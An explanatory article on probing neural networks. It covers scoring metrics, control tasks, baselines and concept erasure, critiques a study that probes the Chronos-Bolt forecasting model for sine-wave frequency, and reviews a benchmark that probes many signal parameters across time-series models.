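# Replicating a probing result on a new target variable: does what holds for one property hold for another?

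## What a probe shows, and what changes when its target changes

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries in its internal layers. As the network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A researcher runs many inputs through a trained network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a known property of each input from those activations alone. This property is the probe's target variable, or target. If the probe predicts the target well on inputs outside its training set, the activations carry information about the target.

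Probing developed in language research, where the early targets were mostly grammatical, and has since spread to other kinds of network. For example, *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues, 2026) probes Chronos-Bolt, a model that forecasts time series, for the frequency of a sine wave.

A result like that covers only one target, so the natural next step is to keep the method and change the target, for example from frequency to phase. How much we can learn from the change depends on what the first result established, which is often less than a high score suggests.

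### How a probe works

Belinkov's 2022 review, *Probing Classifiers*, describes probing a network *f* that has already been trained on its own task. For an input *x*, the network's activations at a given layer form a vector *h*. A probe *g* learns to predict a target *z* from *h*, using a dataset of inputs with known values of *z*, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score therefore depends on the network, the layer, the probe and the probing dataset together. Belinkov also points out that the researcher has to choose *z* in advance, so probing finds only properties the researcher thought to look for.

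Most of the probes in what follows are linear. For a target that is a single number, the formula that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give for a linear probe comes down to

ẑ = w · h + b

where the weights w and the constant b are what the probe learns. Suppose a layer has just three units, the target is a signal's frequency in hertz, and training yields w = (4, −2, 1) and b = 10. A new signal produces the activations h = (3, 1, 2). The prediction is 4×3 − 2×1 + 1×2 + 10 = 22 Hz, against a true frequency of 20 Hz. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but the arithmetic is the same. When a linear probe predicts a target on held-out data (data that took no part in its training), the target is linearly recoverable at that layer.

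### Scores

For numerical targets, the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared distances between the true values and their mean. For example, if four held-out signals have true frequencies of 10, 20, 30 and 40 Hz and the probe predicts 12, 22, 29 and 37 Hz, the squared errors add up to 18 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 500, so R² is 1 − 18/500, or 0.964. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the mean every time scores 0, and a probe that does worse than guessing the mean has a negative score.

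Raw error is unsuitable for comparing probes on different targets because it depends on each target's units and how much its values vary. The frequency probe in the example has a mean squared error of 4.5. If a new probe for amplitude learned nothing and predicted 1.3 every time, while the true values were 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, its mean squared error would be only 0.05, but its R² would be 0. R² corrects for units and variance, but the same errors produce a lower R² when the target varies less. The four frequency errors in the example would give an R² of just 0.1 on signals of 22, 24, 26 and 28 Hz. Anyone comparing two targets therefore needs to know the range of each as well as the R².

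For a target that is a category, accuracy is the share of correct predictions. It is misleading when one category dominates. If 90 of 100 signals have no trend, a probe that always predicts "no trend" has an accuracy of 0.90. Macro-F1 reveals this failure because it averages the F1 scores of the categories with equal weight. A category's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's predictions of that category that are correct) and recall (the share of the category's true members that the probe identifies). The constant probe has an F1 score of 0.95 for "no trend" and 0 for "trend", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

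AUROC, which applies to yes-or-no targets, is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5, and a lower value means the ranking is reversed. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between yes and no, so if all of a probe's outputs shift down on new data, it can classify every example as "no" and still have a perfect AUROC.

### What else could produce a high score

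Belinkov considers a probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high or low depends on what could produce the same score if the network had learned nothing about the target.

The probe itself may have learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, with part of speech as the target and 45 possible tags. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word from the activations and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger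 one could have achieved much of its score by memorising.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnatural. A word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solver only memorises. That is true, but such a task still seems a reasonable way to measure memorisation. Belinkov also reports that later work found the paper's alternative criterion almost equivalent to the control-task criterion.

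A new target also needs a new control. The word-level control works because words recur, so a probe can learn a word's random tag in training and reuse it in the test. If every example gets its own random label, there is nothing to reuse, and held-out accuracy stays at chance however large the probe is. The control therefore has to reproduce whatever shortcut the new target offers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a patch made with a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled-label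 control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The network's training may also have had little to do with the score. A random-weights baseline checks this by fitting the same probe to the same architecture with untrained weights. Random layers scramble the input without destroying it, and a probe can undo much of the scrambling. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applied this test to the language model BERT, using the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews as the target and 100 random reinitialisations as the baseline. Every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. When the target was part of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks.

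The same paper probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places. The word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, already gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through randomised layers gave about 0.38, and the trained network scored significantly higher than that. Training therefore added something, but anyone comparing the trained network only with guessing would have credited its layers with structure that was already in the embeddings.

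If probes do equally well on a trained network and one with random weights, the trained network may still encode the information, and the two probes may succeed in different ways. Hewitt and Liang got 96.3% accuracy on part of speech from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on word identity.

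An input baseline predicts the target from the raw input, or from simple statistics of it, without using the network. If it does as well as the probe, the network has not made the target any easier to read. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measure how much information about the target the activations add to the baseline. With context-free word embeddings as the baseline, they found that properties such as part of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier studies had thought. The input baseline also changes with the target. A signal's average is trivial to compute from the raw input and its frequency is less trivial, so equal probe scores on the two would not mean the same thing.

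Someone repeating another group's work also needs a positive control, which means rerunning the probe on the original target in the new pipeline. If the probe fails on both targets, the most likely cause is the pipeline.

### Present is not the same as used

A probe can pass all of these checks and still detect information that the network does not use. Belinkov attributes this to the probe being trained separately from the network's own task, so the probe's score cannot show whether that task depends on the target. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing, which later layers never access. The most direct evidence in Belinkov's review comes from Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained networks on data in which the target had the same value in every example, making it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the target from the networks'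 activations.

Showing that a network uses a property requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, the researcher removes the component of the activations along the probe's weights, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, and checks whether the network's output gets worse. Results from interventions have been mixed. According to Belinkov, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust activations, which improved a language model's performance on examples that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes had read well and found that this did not necessarily hurt the language model's performance much. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found the same mismatch among single neurons. They ranked neurons in multilingual BERT by importance for grammatical attributes, and the ranking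 that best identified the neurons the model used was not the one that gave probes the best accuracy. They concluded that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same.

Negative results need similar care. If erasing a direction does no harm, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note. A low score does not prove that the information is absent either, because the probe may be unable to read the form in which it is encoded. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which language models represent the days of the week around a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, a linear probe for the day as a number from 1 to 7 could reach an R² of at most 0.66. If the target were instead encoded as the sine and cosine of the day's angle, a linear probe on the same activations could predict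 it perfectly.

### Three things "does it transfer?" can mean

People who ask whether a probing result transfers to a new target may mean any of three questions, and the answers can differ.

Refitting means training a new probe on the new target while keeping the network and the probing method the same. A probe's success on one target gives little assurance that a new probe will succeed on another. Lee and colleagues argue that evidence of a linear representation for one feature cannot justify the claim for another. Their survey cites a study of two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, that found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but found none for relations whose terms occur together less often, such as company and chief executive.

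**Unchanged application** means running the trained probe, with its weights fixed, on data where the target has a different definition or takes a different form. This makes sense only if the new target is in some way still the old one. A probe trained on the frequency of pure sine waves might work on noisy ones, but reading its output as their amplitude would be meaningless. A shared name is weak evidence that two targets are the same. Lee and colleagues contrast two studies of "gender" in language models, one built on word pairs like king and queen and the other on gender bias in sentences about a nurse. If the old probe fails, refitting may still succeed, because the information can lie along a different direction in the activations.

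Besides a score, probing studies usually name the layer where the target is easiest to read, and sometimes claim that the network relies on the target. These findings may not carry over to a new target even when refitting the probe works perfectly. In the BERT experiments of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, part of speech was most readable in the middle layers, while the margin for sentiment over random networks grew towards the later ones. Even for one target, the best layer can depend on the metric. In Hewitt and Liang's study, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). An intervention on frequency tests only whether the network relies on frequency, so a causal claim about a new target needs its own intervention.

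### Is a new target a replication?

Psychologists have debated what counts as repeating a study since long before probing existed. One review counted 18 types of replication, according to *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, but most of the discussion concerns two, direct and conceptual. In *On the scientific superiority of conceptual replications for scientific progress*, Crandall and Sherman (2016) define a direct replication as an attempt to match the original as closely as possible, with the same materials, manipulations and dependent variables. A conceptual replication tests the same underlying hypothesis by other means and may change any of these. Crandall and Sherman treat the difference as one of degree. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) gives similar definitions. In a direct replication,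 an independent team varies only the implementation, while in a conceptual one it redesigns the experiment around the same hypothesis.

The target is the dependent variable in a probing study, so a study that changes it is not a direct replication by Crandall and Sherman's definition, even if the rest of the code is identical. The closest analogue may be "quasireplication", which *The role of replication studies in ecology* describes as repeating a study in a different species or ecosystem to test how far a finding generalises.

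Whether a study with a new target counts as a conceptual replication depends on how much the original study claimed. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) count a study as a replication of an earlier claim only if any outcome would bear on that claim, so that a contrary result would lower confidence in it. If a contrary result would only show a limit on where the claim applies, the study is a test of generalisability. For example, if the original claim is that a certain network's activations carry information about frequency, a failed probe for phase doesn't count against that claim, so the phase study is a generalisability test. But if the claim is that the network linearly encodes the parameters that define its input signal, the same failure does count against it, because phase is one of those parameters.

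Nosek and Errington warn against waiting until the results are in to decide whether a study counts as a replication, because it is then tempting to dismiss a failure as no replication at all. Crandall and Sherman observe that when a conceptual replication fails, people first suspect its methods. The positive control is the best answer to that suspicion. It is also the only part of the study that can count as a direct replication, because it keeps the original target.

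## The starting result: frequency in a forecasting model

The study by Pagani and colleagues is a good reference point for changing the target variable. They probe a forecasting model on pure sine waves, the simplest signals available, and then intervene to test whether its forecasts depend on the information the probes read. The probing results hold up fairly well, with some gaps, but the causal results do not.

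### The model and the signals

Chronos-Bolt is a time-series foundation model, a large network pretrained on many numerical series so that it can forecast new ones without retraining. Amazon trained the family on nearly 100 billion observations, according to *Chronos-Bolt (Tiny)*, its page for the version used in the study. That version has 9 million parameters and is the smallest of four. Amazon now lists Chronos-2 as the successor to Chronos-Bolt, but Pagani and colleagues chose the older model as a cleaner baseline.

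The model rescales its input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cuts it into patches of 16 consecutive samples and turns each patch into a vector. An encoder processes these vectors, and a decoder with four blocks uses the encoder's output to compute a state. This state has 256 dimensions in the configuration file from AutoGluon, the toolkit Amazon recommends for running Chronos. An output layer converts the state into nine forecast quantiles for each of the next 64 samples. To forecast further ahead, the model appends its own forecast to the input and runs again.

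The inputs are sine waves, x[n] = sin(2πfn/512), with whole-number frequencies f from 2 to 250 Hz. Each input window has 512 samples at 512 samples per second, so it lasts one second. At this sampling rate, a wave above 256 Hz would be indistinguishable from a slower one, and the 250 Hz limit leaves a small margin.

To get several examples of each frequency, Pagani and colleagues slid the window along the wave one sample at a time, so that each window starts at a different phase. The windows eventually repeat, and the number of distinct ones is 512 divided by the greatest common divisor of the frequency f and 512. The study uses one fewer than that, up to a cap. An odd frequency can provide 511 windows before the cap, but 32 Hz can provide only 15.

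Each probe predicts whether a wave's frequency is below or above a boundary, not its value in hertz. There are seven boundaries, each with its own task. The task called Mid divides the whole range into low and high, and the other six make finer divisions. The study fits a linear probe for each task after each of the four decoder blocks and after the output layer.

### Scoring a probe in bits

The scores come from description-length probing, which Voita and Titov developed in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) because accuracy often fails to separate real targets from random ones. In this method, a hypothetical sender knows both the activations and the labels of a dataset, and must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who knows only the activations. Without a probe, a label with K equally likely values takes log₂ K bits, which is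 one bit for a choice between low and high. With a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, the label takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct but large when it is confident and wrong.

The receiver does not start with a trained probe, so the two sides build one as they go. The sender transmits a first batch of labels at full price. Both sides train the same probe on that batch, the sender uses it to encode the next one, and they repeat this until the receiver has every label. The total cost L is the sum of −log₂ p over all the labels, where each p comes from the probe before it trained on that label. Pagani and colleagues convert this into

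space saving = 1 − L / L_uniform

where L_uniform is the cost without a probe. A value near 1 means that the activations make the labels almost free to send, and 0 means that they do not help.

Suppose there are eight windows in four batches of two. The untrained probe gives each correct label in the first batch a probability of 0.5, and training raises this to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 for the later batches. Encoding the labels takes 2, 0.64, 0.30 and 0.15 bits for the four batches, about 3.1 in total. Without a probe it takes 8 bits, so the space saving is 1 − 3.1/8, or 0.61. The early batches lower the score even though the probe ends up giving correct labels a probability of 0.95. In a dataset of thousands of windows, the early batches hardly affect the score, provided the probe learns quickly.

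Space saving can also be negative. If the labels are random but the probe has picked up a chance pattern and gives a probability of 0.8 to one answer every time, it will be right half the time, using 0.32 bits when right and 2.32 bits when wrong. The average is 1.32 bits a label, and the space saving is −0.32.

Voita and Titov tried the method on the part-of-speech task and the random word-level tags of Hewitt and Liang. At ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. But the real tags took only 96 kilobits to transmit, while the random ones took 515, because the probe needed far more data to learn the random tags.

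### What the probes found

Space saving was close to 1 after all four decoder blocks, on all seven tasks, and accuracy was nearly perfect. Results were worse at the output layer, where accuracy averaged 0.957 and rose steadily from 0.861 for the lowest boundary to 0.995 for the highest. The length of the forecast may be part of the reason, because 64 samples last an eighth of a second, less than one full cycle of any wave below 8 Hz. With random labels, space saving was zero or negative everywhere.

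Pagani and colleagues also broke accuracy down by frequency. In every task but one, accuracy fell near the boundary, as one would expect. There were also isolated dips at 32, 112, 160 and 224 Hz, which they attribute mainly to how the model cuts its input into patches.

Moving forward by one patch adds 16 to n, which adds 2πf × 16/512 = 2πf/32 to the sine wave's angle. At 32 Hz this is one full turn, so x[n + 16] = x[n] for every n, and all 32 patches in the window are identical. The same happens at 64 Hz, 96 Hz and all higher multiples of 32 Hz, where each patch contains two, three or more whole cycles. Pagani and colleagues call this patch-stride aliasing and argue that a sequence of identical patches leaves the model with less temporal resolution.

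The derivation is correct, but it does not fully explain the dips. As they acknowledge, there is no dip at 96 Hz, which is a multiple of 32, and there is one at 112 Hz, which is not. A 112 Hz wave completes 3.5 cycles per patch, so each patch is the previous one upside down. Even when all patches are identical, a single patch is enough to tell 32 Hz from 64 Hz, because it contains one cycle of the first wave or two of the second. The model loses only the extra clue of how the signal shifts from one patch to the next.

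A simpler explanation for the four dips is that those frequencies have few windows. The frequencies 32, 160 and 224 Hz have at most 15 each, and 112 Hz has at most 31. Pagani and colleagues divide these at random among training, validation and test sets. If a fifth of them go to the test set, 32 Hz has three test windows, and two errors bring its accuracy down to 0.33. There is no dip at 96 Hz, which also has at most 15 windows, but that could be luck. Drawing 100 random phases for every frequency, as the study does in its later intervention, would show which explanation is right.

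The evidence that patches affect the forecasts themselves is better. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared Chronos-Bolt models with patches of 1 and 16 samples on signals that mix a slow wave with a fast one. The model with 16-sample patches largely failed to reproduce the fast wave. Yu and colleagues also describe aliasing, but they expect it when a repeating pattern does not line up with the patches, whereas Pagani and colleagues see problems when it does. Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Zeus*, give each time step its own token instead of using patches at the input, because patches lose fine detail. Any effect of 16-sample patches may therefore be absent in other architectures.

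### New windows, old frequencies

The random split raises a more serious problem than the dips. Pagani and colleagues check that no window appears in two sets, but they split by window rather than by frequency, so the probe never has to classify a frequency that is absent from its training data. For example, a test window at 101 Hz is new only in its phase, because the training set almost certainly contains many other windows at 101 Hz.

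The probe could succeed by learning a separate answer for each frequency. A linear probe with 256 weights and a constant can fit any assignment of two labels to up to 257 points, unless the points fall in a special arrangement. The study has 249 frequencies, so if each one produced a tight cluster of activations, a probe could label all the clusters correctly even if the network did not arrange them from low to high.

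The random labels do not rule out that the probe memorises frequencies in the real task, because each window gets its own label. Two windows at 101 Hz can have opposite labels, so space saving will be zero or below whether or not the probe memorises frequencies in the real task. The equivalent of the word-level control would assign one random label to each frequency. Hewitt and Liang note that the share of test items whose type also occurs in training sets the ceiling on performance in such a control. Here that share would be close to 100%.

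The choice of control makes a large difference. Voita and Titov's probe compressed the random word-level tags by a factor of 9.89, a space saving of 0.90, compared with 0.98 for the real tags. Their probe was larger than the linear ones in the frequency study, but the figures show how well a probe can score on random labels when it can memorise them.

Pure memorisation is still not the most likely explanation for the frequency result. Accuracy drops near the boundaries, which suggests that neighbouring frequencies have similar activations and that the network therefore arranges them in some order. A direct test would be to leave entire frequencies out of training, for example every fifth one, and score the probe only on those.

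### How much comes from the trained network

Pagani and colleagues report no input baseline, but we can partly infer one from a theorem in *LEACE* (2023). If two classes have the same average input, no linear probe can beat a constant guess on log-loss or any other convex loss. A sine wave averaged over all its phases is zero everywhere, whatever its frequency. Low- and high-frequency waves therefore have almost the same average window, so a linear probe on the raw samples would barely beat a constant guess. The processing between the input and the decoder therefore makes frequency linearly recoverable when it was not before.

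That is less impressive than it sounds, because a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, would give the exact answer from the window for every one of these signals. A probe on an untrained network might also succeed. Yu and colleagues proved that a patch embedding with suitable random weights maps patches from different frequency bands to nearly orthogonal subspaces. Their theorem covers only the first step of the network, so it does not show how well a probe on an untrained decoder would score. Still, it means the frequency study needs a random-weights baseline, which it lacks.

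### Erasing the low–high distinction

For the causal test, Pagani and colleagues use LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. It applies the theorem about averages in reverse: it edits the activations until the classes have the same average, after which no linear probe can beat a constant guess. Of all the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest change in mean squared distance. It replaces an activation vector x with

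x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that covaries with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the simplest case, where the activations already vary equally in all directions, suppose that low waves average 1 along some direction and an equal number of high waves average 5. LEACE sets every activation to 3 along that direction and leaves the others alone. For a target with two classes it never removes more than one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, so here it removes at most one of the decoder's 256.

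The study erases the low and high labels of task Mid. It fits the erasers in order, each on activations changed by the earlier ones, so that a later eraser can remove whatever the network has rebuilt. The model then receives a sine wave and generates 512 more samples, 64 at a time. A Fourier transform finds the strongest frequency in the generated signal, and the score is the root mean squared error between that frequency and the true one. In the table, blocks 0 to 3 are the decoder blocks and 4 is the output layer.

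| Erased at | Error (Hz) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 137.71 | |
| 0 | 137.55 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 137.98 | +0.27 |
| 2 | 138.57 | +0.86 |
| 3 | 139.92 | +2.21 |
| 4 | 134.25 | −3.46 |
| 0, 1 | 138.20 | +0.49 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 139.48 | +1.77 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 139.04 | +1.33 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 140.11 | +2.40 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 140.75 | +3.04 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 139.59 | +1.88 |
| 3, 4 | 140.62 | +2.91 |

All changes are statistically significant except those for block 1 alone and blocks 0 and 1 together. Pagani and colleagues conclude that erasing this one distinction is enough to impair generation, and that the network stores frequency redundantly across its layers. They compare the highest error, 140.75, with 145.06, which they call the theoretical upper bound for a complete loss of frequency information.

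### Why the error figures cannot support the causal claim

The figure of 145.06 is the error of a model that always predicts 0 Hz. A model with no information about frequency could do much better by always predicting the mean, 126 Hz. Its error would be the standard deviation of the whole numbers from 2 to 250, which is √((249² − 1)/12), or 71.9 Hz.

The unmodified model's error over this range is 137.71 Hz, almost twice that of a constant guess. Its R² is −2.67, and the most damaging erasure lowers it to −2.83. The experiment was meant to show that removing frequency information makes the model reproduce frequency less accurately, but the model was already worse than a constant guess before any was removed.

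Pagani and colleagues report that the unmodified model is accurate up to about 25 Hz, becomes increasingly unstable above that, and collapses above 130 Hz. Most of its overall error comes from the collapse. If the model were exact up to 130 Hz and answered 0 Hz for everything above, its error would already be 134.4 Hz. If an erasure changed every forecast from 2 to 25 Hz from the right answer to 0 Hz, and changed nothing else, the overall error would rise only from 137.71 to 137.79 Hz. An increase of 3 Hz therefore has to come largely from frequencies that the model was already getting wrong.

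Another awkward feature of the table is that its largest change is an improvement, a drop of 3.46 Hz after erasure at the output layer. Pagani and colleagues suggest that this layer may amplify errors, and they interpret the smaller improvement at block 0 as later layers compensating for the loss. Compensation could explain why an erasure does no harm, but not why it improves the forecasts.

Removing any direction from a network may shift its output slightly up or down, so the effect of an erasure should be compared with that of a random one. In *LEACE*, removing part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. The significance tests in the frequency study can't replace this comparison because they compare each erasure only with the intact model.

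Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, set out four requirements for a convincing erasure experiment. The information must be present, removing it must hurt performance, the harm must exceed that of removing the same number of random directions, and restoring the information must bring performance close to its original level. They showed why the random comparison matters by removing grammatical relations from BERT. An older erasure method cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but removing the same number of random directions cut it even further, to 4.7%, so the drop could not be attributed to the loss of grammatical relations. With LEACE, accuracy was 86.8% after the real erasure and 93.7% after the random one, so the effect was smaller but believable because it exceeded that of the random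 removal.

The frequency study shows that the information is present, as these standards require. Its evidence of harm is weak, and it has neither a random comparison nor a restoration test. Some of its erasures change the generated signals, but it has not shown that the model's forecasts depend on the linear frequency information the probes found. A fairer test would use only the waves up to 25 Hz, which the model can forecast. It could also erase frequency as a numerical value, which LEACE allows under squared error, because removing the low–high distinction may leave much of the finer detail in place.

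### What the study validated

The result that a study of a new target can build on is the probing result, within these limits:

- The model is the frozen tiny version of Chronos-Bolt, with 16-sample patches and a 512-sample input.
- The signal is a single noiseless sine wave with a whole-number frequency between 2 and 250 Hz.
- The target is the side of a boundary on which the frequency lies, for seven boundaries. It is not the frequency in hertz.
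- The readout is a linear probe, with near-complete compression after each of the four decoder blocks and a mean accuracy of 0.957 after the output layer.
- The test windows are new phases of frequencies that mostly also occur in the training set.

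## Thirty-four signal parameters under one probe

The Chronos-Bolt study probes for one property of very simple signals. A researcher can test how far such a result extends by applying the same probing method to many other properties. Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero did this with Aionoscope, a diagnostic benchmark they presented in July 2026. They fitted the same kind of linear probe to 34 signal parameters in 37 systems. Frequency was easy to read in almost all the systems and amplitude in some, but phase and offset were hard to read in all of them. Part of this pattern follows from simple arithmetic, regardless of what the networks have learned.

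### How the benchmark works

Aionoscope generates artificial signals at 500 samples per second by adding components together. There are 14 types of component: a constant, three kinds of noise, four trends, three periodic waves (sine, square and sawtooth) and three events (a spike, a bell-shaped pulse and a sudden change of level). Each signal contains one, two or three of them. The program draws every parameter before producing the signal, so the labels are exact.

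The labels record which components are present in a signal and the components' numerical parameters. AUROC measures how well probes predict presence, and R² measures how well they predict the parameters. Of the 34 parameters, 13 describe waves, 11 trends, 7 events and 3 noise. Each parameter is scored only on signals that have it, so the score for sine frequency comes only from signals that contain a sine.

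Each of the 37 systems is a pretrained model plus an adapter, the code that feeds in the signals and extracts the activations. Some of the models forecast time series, some learn general-purpose representations of them, and some are image models that receive the waveform as a picture. At each layer, the benchmark averages the activations over time into a single vector and fits a linear probe to it.

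Two checks use no network. When the probe receives the true parameters as its input, its mean R² is 0.999, so the fitting and scoring work. When it receives only a list of the components present, its AUROC is perfect but its R² is −0.05, so knowing that a signal contains a sine doesn't help predict the sine's parameters.

In the check that gave 0.999, the probe received phase as the same number it had to predict. The check therefore cannot show that a probe would succeed if a network encoded phase in another form, or that the signal determines every parameter.

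### From frequency to offset

The table gives results for 14 of the 34 parameters in the hardest setting, which mixes three components. For each parameter, it shows the median score across the 37 systems, the range of the middle half and, in the last column, the highest score, using each system's best layer for that parameter. The duty cycle is the share of each cycle that a square wave spends at its high value.

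| Parameter | Median R² | Middle half of systems | Best R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine frequency | 0.907 | 0.844 to 0.945 | 0.968 |
| Logarithmic trend, amplitude | 0.891 | 0.873 to 0.921 | 0.983 |
| Square wave, duty cycle | 0.860 | 0.788 to 0.899 | 0.936 |
| Linear trend, slope | 0.629 | 0.596 to 0.660 | 0.687 |
| Level change, size | 0.579 | 0.520 to 0.654 | 0.720 |
| Sine amplitude | 0.349 | 0.290 to 0.785 | 0.938 |
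| Level change, time | 0.297 | 0.207 to 0.405 | 0.674 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0.203 | 0.122 to 0.362 | 0.752 |
| Spike, time | 0.161 | 0.038 to 0.259 | 0.553 |
| Square wave, phase | 0.115 | 0.038 to 0.196 | 0.542 |
| Sine phase | 0.023 | 0.000 to 0.099 | 0.291 |
| Linear trend, intercept | −0.001 | −0.011 to 0.254 | 0.326 |
| Sine offset | −0.003 | −0.029 to 0.000 | 0.087 |
| Spike, height | −0.014 | −0.050 to −0.002 | 0.105 |

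The frequency result extends well. Pagani and colleagues tested only whether a probe on one model could tell which side of a boundary a pure wave's frequency was on. Here the target is the frequency in hertz and two other components interfere with the wave, yet three quarters of the systems still reach at least 0.844. In the typical system, the result does not extend to any of the sine's other three parameters.

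The median for amplitude is 0.349, just above the lower quartile, while the upper quartile is 0.785. Square and sawtooth amplitudes are skewed the same way. Many systems seem to cluster near 0.3 while a smaller group does much better, so the result for amplitude depends heavily on the model.

The best scores are biased upward because Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero picked the highest value over all systems and layers on the same data that produced the scores, without correcting for the number of candidates. A best score does show that some system made the parameter readable, but we should expect a model chosen in advance to score lower.

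### Knowing what is there without knowing its parameters

Most systems made it easy to tell which components a signal contained. Averaged over mixtures of one, two and three components, 32 of the 37 systems had an AUROC above 0.9. The highest mean R² for predicting the parameters was only 0.689, and it fell to 0.508 with three components.

The rank correlation between AUROC and mean R² was 0.42, so systems that score well on one are only somewhat more likely to score well on the other. TiConvNext, an image model with 1.2 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.979 and a mean R² of 0.419. MantisV2, a time-series model with 4.2 million parameters, had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.959, but the highest mean R², 0.689. TiViT, another image model, had an AUROC of 0.975 and a mean R² of 0.174.

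These models differ in size, training data and much else. *LeNEPA* (Chemeris, Jin and Balestriero, 2026) offers a tighter comparison. It trained networks of the same size on two-component signals from the Aionoscope generator and varied the training method. All the networks learned by predicting parts of their own internal representation of the signal. Adding a term that keeps these representations spread out over time raised the AUROC for recognising components from 0.897 to 0.920 but lowered the R² for their parameters from 0.348 to 0.164. The R² varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.105, but the drop is larger than that.

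The choice of layer also matters more for parameters than for recognising components. Aionoscope has 111 combinations of system and mixture size, and in 88 of them the best layer for parameters was not the last. In those cases, reading the last layer instead lowered R² by a median of 0.050. The last layer was often not the best for recognising components either, but using it lowered AUROC by a median of only 0.003.

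Chemeris and colleagues found that in networks trained to predict their own next representation, the best layers were usually in the middle. They suggest that the deepest layers may specialise in that prediction. In networks trained to fill in masked stretches of the signal, probe scores tended to rise with depth. They also warn that choosing the best layer after seeing the scores gives an upper bound, unless the choice is based on separate labelled data.

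### What standardising the input removes

Many time-series models rescale each input before the first layer, and Chronos-Bolt is one of them. *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) calls this instance-level normalisation and writes it as

x̃(t) = (x(t) − β) / γ

where β and γ come from that window of data alone. In the most common version, β is the window's mean and γ its standard deviation.

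Take a sine wave x(t) = a·sin(ωt) + b with a positive amplitude a, and let the window hold a whole number of periods. The sine averages to zero, so the mean is b. The square of a sine averages to ½, so the variance is a²/2 and the standard deviation is a/√2. The network therefore receives

x̃(t) = (a·sin(ωt) + b − b) / (a/√2) = √2·sin(ωt)

Standardising removes both a and b but keeps frequency and phase. If two waves share a frequency and phase, one with amplitude 3 around a level of 10 and another with amplitude 0.5 around −2 become the same input, and no later layer or probe can tell them apart. Whole periods matter only for the simple factor of √2. If the window cuts a period short, the standardised wave looks slightly different, but a and b still cancel.

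This doesn't harm forecasts, because a forecasting program can multiply the network's output by γ and add β back at the end. The forecast wave then has the right height even though the network's activations contain no information about height. *Time Series as Language* (2026) notes that earlier models typically discard the scale statistics and work only on the normalised series, which is enough for forecasting but can lose information that classification needs.

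*MOMENT* (2024), which introduced a family of time-series models, reports that, as predicted, the model cannot distinguish a series from a copy shifted up or down, because it normalises each signal. It also reports, from plots of the main directions of variation, that the model captures changes in amplitude. That should be impossible for a pure sine under full standardisation. The test signals may have contained another component of fixed size, or the normalisation may have been inexact, as it is when a program adds a small constant to γ to avoid dividing by zero.

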